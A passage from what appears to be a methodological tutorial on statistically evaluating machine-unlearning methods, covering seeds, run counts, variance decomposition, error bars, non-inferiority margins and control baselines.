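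Real requesters would also rarely know as much as these did. Jasiorski and colleagues distinguish attackers who have no access to the model, those who see only its predictions and those who know its parameters. They expect hostile requests to arrive mixed with ordinary ones. An owner can limit adaptive requests by processing all requests in large batches, as in Bob's case, but people then have fewer chances to react to what an updated model reveals about them.

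## How many runs are needed, and what should differ between them?

Cianfarani and Cohen averaged four trials for each requester in their CIFAR-10 experiment. Whether four are enough depends on how much the results vary and on what changes from one trial to the next. An experimenter can redraw four things, and each choice means repeating a different part of the work:

| What the experimenter redraws | Work to repeat |
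|---|---|
| Split into training and test data | Training, removal, retraining baseline |
| Training seed | Training, removal |
| Removal sequence | Removal, retraining baseline |
| Unlearning seed | Removal |

Researchers commonly train one model, run the removal method on it several times with different unlearning seeds and report how much the results vary, because changing only that seed takes the least compute. The reported spread leaves out variation due to the data split, the training seed or the removal sequence. The same method might have done much better or much worse with another training seed.

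### Ten runs from one trained model

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, measured how much such an experiment can miss. In their design, the experimenter trains $I$ models, each with its own training seed, and then runs the removal method $J$ times on each model with different unlearning seeds. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ be the variance between trained models after averaging over unlearning seeds, and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the average variance between runs that start from the same trained model. The variance of the overall mean is

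$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

All $J$ runs on a model share whatever is peculiar to that model, so extra runs shrink only the unlearning term. Extra trained models shrink both terms. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from the trained model:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}.$$

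It is also the correlation between two runs that start from the same trained model. When it is 0, such runs are as useful as independent ones, and when it is 1, runs after the first add no information.

Bad Teacher is a removal method that trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set. When Lanyon and colleagues used it to remove whole classes of photographs, its accuracy on the removed class had an average variance of 2.212 between trained models and 1.659 between runs, in squared percentage points. The ICC from these averages is 0.571. Ten runs on one trained model therefore give a mean with a standard deviation of

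$$\sqrt{2.212 + 1.659/10} \approx 1.54 \text{ points},$$

while ten trained models with one run each give

$$\sqrt{(2.212 + 1.659)/10} \approx 0.62 \text{ points}.$$

Both designs use ten removal runs, but the ten runs on one model carry only as much information as 1.6 independent ones. The experimenter would have no way of noticing this. The ten results would have a standard deviation of about 1.29 points, and dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ would give a standard error of 0.41 points for the mean. That figure is correct for this one trained model but understates the uncertainty about the method in general.

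### Dividing a compute budget

The better design needs nine extra trainings, which add about 2.4 hours because one training averaged 973 seconds. A removal run with Bad Teacher took 3 seconds, but computing the evaluation metrics took another 180 seconds.

Let $c_{\text{train}}$ be the cost of training a model and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ the cost of one removal run with its evaluation. The whole experiment costs $I(c_{\text{train}} + J c_{\text{unlearn}})$. For a fixed budget, the variance of the mean is smallest when

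$$J = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}\cdot\frac{1-\text{ICC}}{\text{ICC}}},$$

rounded to a whole number of at least 1. The best number of runs per model doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so a richer experimenter should train more models and leave $J$ alone. For Bad Teacher the formula gives

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{973}{183}\times\frac{0.429}{0.571}} \approx 2.$$

| Trained models | Runs on each | Compute (seconds) | Standard deviation of the mean (points) |
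|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2,803 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 183,973 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 2 | 2,678 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 2 | 10,712 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1 | 11,560 | 0.62 |

Training two models and running each twice takes slightly less compute than training one model and running it ten times, and gives a more precise mean. A thousand runs on one model would take over two days and barely improve the precision.

The rule's result is sensitive to which computing time is counted. Counting only the 3 seconds would give about 16 runs per model. Lanyon and colleagues list only those 3 seconds for Bad Teacher, but the numbers of runs they recommend fit a time near 183 seconds. They also list an ICC of 0.413, which they got by calculating the ratio for each removed class and averaging the results. That ICC would give $J \approx 2.7$, so two or three runs per model is a reasonable choice with either ICC.

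### Removed and kept classes need different numbers of runs

These estimates come from an unusually large experiment, in which Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 networks with different training seeds. For each class they removed, they ran each removal method ten times on every network, or 750 times in total. They used CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, which groups the same photographs into 20 broad classes. In one set of tests they removed a whole class, and in another a narrow subclass, such as "sea", from its broad class.

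They measured accuracy on test images in both cases, separately for the removed class and the kept classes. Accuracy on the kept classes is therefore close to ordinary test accuracy, and it varied far less. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points for the removal of a subclass, calculated from the average variances over five subclasses:

| Method | Removed: between trained models | Removed: between runs | Kept: between trained models | Kept: between runs |
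|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD (corrected) | 17.2 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| LFSSD (corrected) | 6.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| UNSIR | 5.7 | 5.3 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Random Labels | 2.7 | 6.6 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

UNSIR trains the network on artificial noise to impair its ability to recognise the removed class, then trains it on retained images to restore its performance on the other classes. Random Labels is the random labelling method described earlier.

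The contrast between removed and kept classes comes partly from the number of test images. One changed prediction moves accuracy by a full percentage point on a removed subclass, which has 100 test images, but by about 0.01 points on the kept classes, which have 9,900 between them. The methods also target the removed class, where a slightly stronger or weaker update can flip many predictions at once.

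The number of trained models needed differs just as much. By Lanyon and colleagues' formula, estimating Bad Teacher's mean accuracy on a removed subclass to within about 1 percentage point (with 95% confidence) requires about 43 trained models with four runs each. SSD requires over 1,100 trained models. For the kept classes, one trained model and three runs are enough for Bad Teacher, and SSD needs three trained models.

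A few runs are enough to detect a drop of several points in test accuracy, but removal methods often differ by less than a point. Estimating accuracy on the kept classes to within a quarter of a point takes four trained models with three runs each for Bad Teacher, 38 trained models for SSD, and 64 trained models with two runs each for UNSIR. These figures are averages over only five subclasses, and the number needed varied a lot between subclasses.

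Unlearning seeds matter too. With Random Labels, results on the removed subclass varied more between runs on the same model than between trained models, so the formula gives five runs per model. Some of the variation between runs may come from the hardware, because Lanyon and colleagues left non-deterministic GPU operations switched on. Even two runs with the same seed could therefore differ slightly.

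### Why a method with no randomness still varies

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) involves no randomness. For each parameter, it squares the slope of the loss on each example and averages the squares, once over the forget set and once over the retained data. If the ratio of the two averages exceeds a threshold, SSD shrinks that parameter towards zero. LFSSD, a variant, first rescales the ratios within each layer of the network.

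SSD always produces the same updated model from the same trained model, so the variance between runs is zero and the ICC is 1. Earlier researchers ran the method only once for that reason. But the standard deviation between trained models was 17.2 points on the removed subclass, probably because networks trained with different seeds store what they learned about a class in different parameters. A fixed threshold then selects different parameters in each network, and a small difference in a ratio can determine whether SSD shrinks a parameter.

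The results of a method with no randomness don't always vary widely between trained models, though. When Lanyon and colleagues removed whole classes, the results of LFSSD hardly varied.

The original code for SSD is not quite deterministic because it averages the slopes within each batch before squaring them. If two examples have slopes of 1 and −1, averaging first gives 0, while squaring first gives an average of 1. The result therefore depends on which examples share a batch, and each unlearning seed shuffles the batches differently. Lanyon and colleagues corrected this but did not retune the method's settings. With the correction, the standard deviation between trained models fell from 4.8 to 0.78 points on the kept classes and rose from 2.5 to 17.2 on the removed subclass.

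Using only one trained model can also make the spread look too large. Suppose that the variance between runs is 1 for half of all trained models and 25 for the other half, and that the average result has a variance of 2 between models. The total variance is then $13 + 2 = 15$, but an experimenter with one trained model would see a variance of about 1 or about 25, depending on the model.

### Checks on ranking and language models

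Lanyon and colleagues found the same problem in a system that ranks search results. Ten clients train the system together, and the removal methods try to undo the influence of three malicious ones. Ranking quality varied much more across ten training seeds with one run each than across ten runs from one training seed.

Their check on language models is smaller. They trained Meta's small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, using five training seeds. They then removed 1% of the data from each model with several methods, using one unlearning seed per model. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the scores for both usefulness and forgetting covered nearly the full possible range.

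With only one run per model, this spread combines $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$, and the two can't be separated. The forgetting score is also a p-value from a test of whether the updated and retrained models behave alike, and p-values can vary widely even when the models do behave alike. The variation in usefulness is better evidence that one language model isn't enough, but it comes from five points per method.

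### Adding random removal sequences

Lanyon and colleagues' formula is for a fixed forget set. If the removals are random, the draw of the sequence is another source of variation. Suppose the experimenter trains $I$ models, draws $K$ random sequences, and runs every sequence on every model with $J$ unlearning seeds. The standard result for crossed random effects is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seq}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{both}}}{IK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{IJK}.$$

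Here $\sigma^2_{\text{seq}}$ is the variance between sequences, and $\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$ is the variance from some sequences being harder on some trained models than on others. Every model goes through the same $K$ sequences, so training more models doesn't average out an unlucky set of sequences.

In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) used a scheme of this kind on CIFAR-10. They trained three models, drew three random subsets to remove, and ran each removal method three times on each combination of model and subset, for 27 runs per method. This covers more sources of variation than most evaluations do. However, if every model went through the same three subsets, the model and subset variances are each divided by 3, not 27, in the variance of the mean.

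To see how much that matters, take invented variances of 2 for the trained model, 1 for the subset, 0.5 for the combination and 1.5 for the unlearning seed:

| Scheme | Trained models | Subsets | Removal runs | Standard deviation of the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models × three subsets × three runs | 3 | 3 | 27 | 1.05 |
| Three models, new subset for every run | 3 | 27 | 27 | 0.88 |
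| Everything new for every run | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Everything new for every run | 27 | 27 | 27 | 0.43 |

With these variances, nine completely separate runs give a more precise mean than 27 crossed runs, although they take six more trainings. An experimenter who treated the 27 crossed runs as independent would report about 0.4 instead of the correct 1.05.

The crossed scheme has an advantage when retraining takes a lot of compute, because each new subset needs its own retraining baseline. Three subsets need three baselines, or a few more if the experimenter repeats them with different seeds.

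The number of sequences needed also depends on which accuracy loss the experimenter wants to estimate. The set effect varies between random sequences, but it largely cancels in the accuracy gap because the baseline has lost the same points. Estimating the removal error may therefore take fewer sequences than estimating the total loss, but it also requires enough retrained models to average out the variation caused by the baseline's training seed.

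Changing the order of removal requests can also unintentionally change which random numbers each request gets. If a program draws the numbers from one continuous stream, the third request always gets the third batch, whichever request that is. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, avoid this by tying the random numbers to each request, so a request keeps the same numbers when the order changes.

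### A sorted order is a single condition

A single random order is one sample from a very large number of possible orders, so with $K = 1$ the whole of $\sigma^2_{\text{seq}}$ stays in the variance of the mean, however many models the experimenter trains. A sorting rule without ties allows only one sequence for a given training set, so $\sigma^2_{\text{seq}}$ does not appear in the formula. Repeating that sequence with new seeds improves the estimate for it but gives no information about any other order.

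Comparing random order with oldest first needs many random sequences but only one sorted sequence, with several trained models for both orders. New data splits are also useful, because the same rule then produces a different sequence of points. For an exact method with no random numbers, such as Tavory and colleagues' binned design, only a new split can change the result of a sorted run.

Some sorting rules don't determine the whole removal order. Cianfarani and Cohen define their individual requesters by scores without ties, and mention that breaking ties by a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, would be equivalent. Removing data "class by class" leaves open which class goes first and how to order the points within a class. Ten classes can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, and the results on HIGGS showed that the choice of class can matter. An experimenter who picks the class order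 at random is again sampling from many possible orders, and so needs several draws.

Some sorted orders also depend on the trained model. Cianfarani and Cohen's loss requester ranks the images by how confidently the original model labels them correctly, so a new training seed can change the ranking. The removal sequence then varies only when the model does, and its effect is included in $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$. Using one model's ranking for every trial would keep the sequence the same, but most models would then be tested with a ranking from a different model.

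A test can include thousands of checks but only one sequence of deletions. In *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation*, Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla (2026) study systems that discard near-duplicate records before training, so deleting one record can bring another into the training set. On 1,001 records from the AskUbuntu forum, their update selected the correct records in all 13,056 checks. The checks cover 51 similarity thresholds for near-duplicates, but they reuse one fixed sequence of deletions, and Jayraj and colleagues state that the counts are not independent replicates. The checks are good evidence that the program works, but they give little information about how results would vary with other deletions.

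### How many random sequences to draw

The spread between random sequences can change greatly as the removals go on. In the earlier example of ten groups with ten points each, the learner and the data have no other randomness, so all the variation comes from the sequence:

| Points removed | Average error, random order (%) | Standard deviation between orders (points) | Orders needed for a standard deviation of the mean of 0.5 points |
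|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 80 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 64 |
| 90 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 94 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 1 |

After 50 removals, a single removal order is enough only if the experimenter cares just about the average. Even among ten random orders, there is a 94% chance that none has eliminated a group by then, so a small experiment would probably miss the rare order that has.

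The main experiments in *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) use ten training seeds, one unlearning seed and one fixed forget set for each dataset and removal percentage. To test how much the choice of forget set matters, Cosma and Finke did a further 3,000 runs on ten tabular datasets. They drew five forget sets for each dataset and percentage, and applied four removal methods with five training seeds.

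They measured the networks' internal representations, not accuracy. One of their scores measures how closely each removed record resembles its nearest retained record inside the network, ranked against the same figure for the retained records. It averages 0.5 when removed records are typically as close to their nearest retained record as retained records are. The standard deviation of this score between forget sets was as high as 0.112 for forget sets of 12 records or fewer, and at most 0.015 for those of 1,000 or more. On the Adult data, it fell from 0.026 with 390 removed records to 0.008 with 3,907, about the $\sqrt{10}$-fold decrease expected from averaging over ten times as many records. On a table of bank customers, a similar increase in the number of removed records lowered it only from 0.013 to 0.012.

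Test accuracy need not follow this pattern. Cosma and Finke's score is averaged over the forget set, so it becomes steadier as the forget set grows, whereas test accuracy is averaged over a test set of fixed size. Two small forget sets leave almost identical training data, but as more points are removed, the retained data can differ more from one draw to the next, as in the ten-group example. An experimenter who tests several removal percentages should therefore base the number of sequences on the spread at the percentage where accuracy varies most.

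Results from the same dataset can be correlated, just as results from the same trained model can. Cosma and Finke's main experiments give 100 results per method and removal percentage, from ten datasets with ten training seeds each. For the nearest-record score, they report an ICC of 0.89, here based on the variance between datasets instead of between trained models. With that correlation, the mean of the 100 results has about the same variance as the mean of 11 independent ones. Adding ten more datasets would nearly halve the variance of the average over datasets, while adding training seeds would hardly reduce it.

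## What does a reported spread show, and when does it support a claim that accuracy was kept?

Suppose an experimenter tests a removal method in five runs. Each run has a new random split into training and test data, a new training seed and a new removal sequence. At the last step of each sequence, the experimenter measures the test accuracy of the updated model and of the retraining baseline. With invented accuracies, the results are:

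| Run | Retrained (%) | Updated (%) | Updated minus retrained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0 | 83.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 86.5 | 85.6 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 86.8 | 85.4 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 82.8 | 82.2 | −0.6 |
| Mean | 85.1 | 84.5 | −0.6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.69 | 1.48 | 0.59 |

The last column is the accuracy gap with its sign reversed, so a loss has a minus sign.

### Four descriptions of the same runs

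The updated model's average accuracy is 84.5%, and there are four common ways to describe the spread around it:

| Measure | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.48 points | How far a single run typically lies from the average |
| Standard error | 0.66 points | How far the average of five runs typically lies from the average of very many |
| 95% confidence interval | 82.7% to 86.3% | Which values of that long-run average are compatible with the five runs |
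| Range | 82.2% to 85.6% | The worst and best results so far |

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. A 95% confidence interval for the average extends 2.78 standard errors either side of it for five runs, and close to 1.96 for many runs. This assumes that the runs are independent and their results roughly normally distributed.

With more runs, the standard deviation settles near a fixed value, the standard error and confidence interval shrink, and the range widens. For normally distributed results, the range averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 3.7 with twenty. Judged by its range, a method can therefore look steadier only because its developers ran it fewer times.

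None of these numbers describes a rare failure well. In the earlier ten-group example, nearly every run has no error after 50 random removals, and a rare one has an error of 5%. The error would be reported as 0.03 ± 0.4%, which wrongly suggests that some errors are negative. Lanyon and colleagues similarly warn that the usual intervals can be unreliable for accuracies near 0 or 100%. They suggest alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which can't extend below 0 or above 100%.

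### What "± 0.3" can mean

Many papers print an average with a "±" and a number. A reader can't interpret the number without knowing which measure it is and how many runs went into it:

| "± 0.3" is | Runs | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3 | 0.30 | ± 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 0.30 | ± 0.21 |
| Standard error | 3 | 0.52 | ± 1.29 |
| Standard error | 10 | 0.95 | ± 0.68 |
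| Half-width of the 95% interval | 3 | 0.12 | ± 0.30 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 10 | 0.42 | ± 0.30 |

The uncertainty about the average differs sixfold between the second row and the third.

The reader also has to know what varied, such as the unlearning seed or the trained model. Sometimes the reported spread isn't across repeated runs. Lanyon and colleagues list Bad Teacher's variance between trained models as 2.212 ± 2.926, where the second number is the standard deviation across removed classes and datasets. This large standard deviation means the variance was much larger for some classes than for others. The range isn't an interval for the true value, because it includes negative numbers and a variance can't be negative.

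Cosma and Finke report test accuracy after removing 10% of the data. It was 83.5 ± 6.8% for fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the retained data, and 82.2 ± 7.2% for NegGrad+, which adds gradient ascent on the forget set. Each standard deviation pools ten datasets with ten training seeds each, so much of it probably reflects how hard the datasets are. Accuracy on a single dataset would probably vary by less than 7 points from run to run.

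### Subtracting before averaging

In the five-run example, the accuracies of both models vary by more than a point, largely because some splits have easier test cases, which help both models. Subtracting one accuracy from the other within each run removes this shared variation, and the standard deviation of the differences is only 0.59 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two language models answering the same questions, and it works equally well for runs. If $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of results, the standard error of the average difference is

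$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{upd}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{ret}}^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_{\text{upd}}\,\text{SE}_{\text{ret}}}.$$

Here $r$ is 0.94 and the standard error is 0.26 points. Without pairing, the last term disappears and the standard error is 1.01. From the same ten accuracies, the 95% interval for the difference is about −1.33 to 0.13 with pairing and −2.9 to 1.7 without it.

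As with any accuracy gap, the baseline has to come from the same removal sequence, step and split. If the splits differed, the gap would also reflect differences in how hard their test cases are.

Matching the training seeds as well is less dependable. Cosma and Finke gave the original and retrained models the same seed to compare the networks' internal representations. The comparison worked when every training step used the whole dataset. When they trained on small batches, their measure changed sign for three of the four methods, because the batches differed between the two training runs.

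Checking whether error bars overlap is a common but poor way to compare two methods, even when their runs are not paired. If two independent averages have the same standard error $s$, their 95% intervals overlap until the averages are $3.92s$ apart, but a difference of $2.77s$ is already significant at the 5% level. Bars of one standard error separate at $2s$, before the difference reaches significance.

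Miller illustrates this with two fictional models that score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics questions, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their 95% intervals overlap, from 64.1% to 66.9% and from 61.6% to 64.4%, but the interval for the paired difference is 1.2 to 3.8 points, which excludes zero.

In Cosma and Finke's results, too, fine-tuning and SCRUB were only about 1 point more accurate on the retained data than gradient ascent and NegGrad+, with standard deviations near 7 points. The error bars overlap almost completely, yet the differences were statistically significant in pairwise tests.

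### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The interval from −1.33 to 0.13 includes zero, so a researcher could correctly report no significant difference from retraining. But the interval also includes losses of more than a point, so it does not show that the method preserved accuracy.

This mistake is easier to make with less evidence. With only the first two runs, the interval would be −5.0 to 3.9, so even a 5-point loss would be compatible with the data. Some tests can't detect any difference in a small experiment. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, never gives a two-sided p-value below 0.06 with five pairs, even if the updated model does worse every time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, reports such results as "no difference detected" and never treats them as equivalence.

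A claim of preservation needs a margin, the largest loss that the owner would accept, fixed before anyone sees the results. A non-inferiority test then starts from the assumption that the loss is at least that large and asks whether the data rule it out. If $\mu$ is the true average difference (updated minus retrained), $\delta$ the margin and $\bar d$ the observed average, the hypotheses and the test statistic are

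$$H_0: \mu \le -\delta, \qquad H_1: \mu > -\delta, \qquad T = \frac{\bar d + \delta}{\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Equivalently, the experimenter checks whether the whole confidence interval lies above $-\delta$.

Non-inferiority tests are common in medicine. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The researchers had set a margin of 8 percentage points. The difference in the main outcome was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so they accepted the lower dose as non-inferior.

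With a 1-point margin, the five runs give $T = 0.4/0.26 \approx 1.5$, and the test requires 2.78 to match a 95% interval. They show neither harm nor preservation. Other intervals would support other conclusions:

| 95% interval for the difference (points) | Loss shown? | Loss under 1 point shown? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0.3 | No | Yes |
| −0.99 to −0.21 | Yes | Yes |
| −1.33 to 0.13 | No | No |
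| −2.4 to −0.5 | Yes | No |

The second row shows what the example would give with 11 runs if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same. The loss would then be statistically significant but still small enough to accept. With enough runs, almost any loss becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter.

Researchers also have to fix the confidence level in advance. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends reporting a 90% interval beside the margin, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. For the five runs, this interval is −1.16 to −0.04. It still doesn't support the claim that accuracy was kept, but it now narrowly excludes zero, so a researcher who set the level after seeing the results could choose whether to report a loss.

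Accuracy above the baseline can be a warning sign in data removal, as with SCRUB's 20-point advantage over retraining, but a non-inferiority test does not check for it. Claiming that an updated model is neither more nor less accurate than a retrained one requires an equivalence test, in which the whole interval for the accuracy difference must lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

### Where the margin comes from

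Published margins have different justifications. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compares two classifiers of photographs from inside the digestive tract and allows a margin of 3 percentage points because a doctor reviews every result. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* allows 2 points because its 2,000 test items are too few to detect a smaller difference. That is a reason to collect more test items, but it doesn't show that a 2-point loss is harmless. A model that is 95% accurate would make 40% more errors if it lost 2 points.

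Readers may disagree with any margin, so it helps to report the smallest one the data support, as *Accuracy Is Not Enough* does. For the five runs, that margin is 1.33 points, using the 95% interval. On this evidence, an owner who can tolerate a 2-point loss could accept the method, but not one who can tolerate only a 1-point loss.

The experimenter should also compare every updated model in a sequence with the retraining baseline. If each model were compared only with the one before it, a method could lose half a point of accuracy at each of 20 requests and pass a 1-point margin every time, even though it lost 10 points in total.

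### Noise from the test set

A test set is a sample of the cases the model will face, so accuracy on it is an estimate. For a model with true accuracy $a$ and $n$ independent test cases, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 85% accuracy on 1,000 cases, the standard error is 1.1 points, and a 95% interval extends about 2.2 points either way. With 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.36 points. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the formula for this standard error roughly matched the spread they saw when they repeatedly resampled the data for three classification tasks.

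Testing both models on the same cases removes much of this noise from the difference in accuracy, because only cases where the models disagree affect that difference. Suppose that, of 1,000 cases, the retrained model alone is right on 25 and the updated model alone is right on 19. The difference is −0.6 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{44}/1000$, or 0.66 points. The interval still runs from −1.9 to 0.7 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 points would take about 7,000 test cases.

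Repeating the run with new seeds on the same 1,000 cases doesn't reduce this noise, because the average converges on the accuracy for those particular cases. Adding test cases doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the random starting weights usually contributed less than half as much variance as the choice of data. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training variation in a language model was about twice as large as the sampling error from 1,000 test questions. Either source can be the larger one, so an experimenter has to measure both.

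The formula fails when test cases come in related groups. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Several records from one customer could have the same effect on a tabular benchmark.

### Splits that share data

The five runs used new splits, so their spread includes some noise from the choice of test cases. But the runs are not independent, because all the splits come from one dataset. If each split puts 80% of the records in the training set, any two training sets share about 80% of their records, so an unusual record can influence several runs.

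Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out a correction. Let $J$ be the number of splits, $\sigma^2$ the variance of one result, $\rho$ the correlation between two of them and $S^2$ their sample variance. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[S^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

The correlation increases the variance of the mean and at the same time makes the results look more alike, so the usual estimate $S^2/J$ is too small on both counts. Multiplying $S^2$ by $1/J + \rho/(1-\rho)$ would be correct, but the experimenter doesn't know $\rho$. Nadeau and Bengio replace it with the share of the data used for testing, which gives

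$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\text{mean}) = \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)S^2.$$

For the five runs, the correction raises the factor from 0.2 to 0.45 and the standard error from 0.26 to 0.39 points. The interval widens to between −1.69 and 0.49, so the evidence that accuracy was kept is weaker than it first appeared. With 100 splits and the same standard deviation, the uncorrected standard error would be 0.06 points and the corrected one 0.30. The corrected error would not fall below 0.29 however many splits were used.

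Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction by drawing 500 small datasets from a collection of 20,000 records about printed letters. They set their tests to give false alarms 10% of the time. The uncorrected test gave them far more often, while the corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly under.

The correction is still a rule of thumb. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) describes a setting where it overstates the variance, while the ordinary paired test understates it whenever the correlation is positive. Overstating the variance is the safer mistake when claiming that accuracy was kept. In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), the corrected standard error was about 4.8 times the uncorrected one with 200 overlapping training sets.

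Repeated runs can also share settings from a single round of tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues compared such runs with independent ones, each tuned from scratch. When only the starting weights changed, even 100 runs gave an estimate that was at best about as precise as one from two independent runs. Changing the data split and every other random choice except the tuning worked much better, and on some tasks came close to the precision of 100 independent runs in about a fiftieth of the computing time. A removal experiment that tunes the method on one forget set and reuses those settings everywhere could show the same pattern.

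### What an average over orders hides

Suppose that, compared with retraining, a method loses 0.2 points of accuracy on 90% of removal orders and 6 points on the other 10%. Its average loss is 0.78 points. An experimenter who tested 1,000 random orders would get a confidence interval for the average loss of roughly 0.67 to 0.89 points, so the method would pass a 1-point margin despite losing 6 points on about 100 of those orders. A second method that loses 0.9 points on every order has a worse average, but an owner will process only one order and may reasonably prefer the second method to avoid the risk of a 6-point loss.

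Averaging can also change the shape of a curve. If accuracy drops by 5 points at step 20 in one order and at step 60 in another, the average curve has two drops of 2.5 points, which neither order produced. Drawing a thin line for each order behind the average shows each order's actual drops. Lanyon and colleagues plot their search-ranking runs this way, with a shaded band for the standard deviation.

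A report should therefore give the result for each order, including the worst, along with the full curves. It should also give the accuracy gap for the worst order beside its accuracy, since low accuracy may come from which data were removed rather than the order of removal. With very few requests, an experimenter can find the worst order by trying them all. Wang and colleagues did this with sets of four requests, which have 24 possible orders, although they measured distance from a retrained reference, not accuracy. Trying every order is impractical with ten or more requests, and the worst of 20 tested orders may be far from the worst possible.

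The worst result is also partly due to chance. If 20 orders all have a true loss of 0.6 points, and each loss is estimated with a standard error of 0.5, the worst of the 20 estimates will average about 1.5 points. To check whether an order is really worse than the others, the experimenter should either run it again with new seeds and report the new estimate separately, or use a stricter threshold for all 20 comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends such a correction together with pairing when researchers rank several models on the same questions.

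The claim that a method stayed within the margin on every tested order requires no such correction. Each order's interval has to lie above $-\delta$, so a method that truly fails on one order can pass only if that order's own test gives a false pass. But noise makes 20 tests harder to pass than one, so a good method may need many runs per order to pass them all.

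## What would a fair comparison look like?

A method that removes nothing can pass a test that measures only accuracy, so a fair comparison needs the unchanged model as a control. The experimenter evaluates this control on the same sequences and at the same steps as the removal methods.

How easily the unchanged model passes depends on which data people ask to remove. In Benarroch and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, ignoring all 100 requests would have left accuracy 0.1 points from the retraining baseline. In Cianfarani and Cohen's CIFAR-10 experiment, the unchanged network was about 5 points more accurate than retraining after random removals and 25 points more accurate after adaptive ones. It would fail an equivalence test there for being too accurate, but it would pass a non-inferiority test. An unchanged model can fail a non-inferiority test only when retraining without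 harmful data, such as mislabelled records, improves accuracy.

A second retrained model, with a different training seed, is a good control for complete removal. Comparing it with the first shows how much two models differ by chance when neither has seen the forget set. If a measure of removal doesn't distinguish the unchanged model from the second retrained one, it can't be used to judge a removal method in that setting.

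*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) shows why the first control matters. The paper tests certified removal, which updates a linear classifier with Newton steps and relies on noise from the original training to hide any remaining error. Accuracy was 94.76% both before the first removal and after 1,000 random removals from 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so ignoring the requests would have given the same score. The evidence that the data are gone comes from the certificate. The same kind of classifier scored 96.73% without noise, so about 2 points of accuracy were lost before any data were removed.

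### Do random forget sets leave anything to remove?

Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, left ordinary random forget sets out of their experiments because, they argue, randomly chosen examples carry no meaningful information beyond what the remaining examples provide, so there is nothing to remove. If they are right, removing random examples can't test a removal method.

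Part of the argument holds up. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove that a retrained model should do about as well on a random forget set $F$ as on new cases:

$$\Pr\big(|a_{\text{test}} - a_F| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}.$$

With 5,000 removed examples, the chance of a difference of 2 points or more is at most 3.7%. *Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements consistent with this. After a random 10% of CIFAR-10 was removed, the retrained network mislabelled 5.28% of the removed photographs and 5.62% of the test photographs, a difference of 0.34 points.

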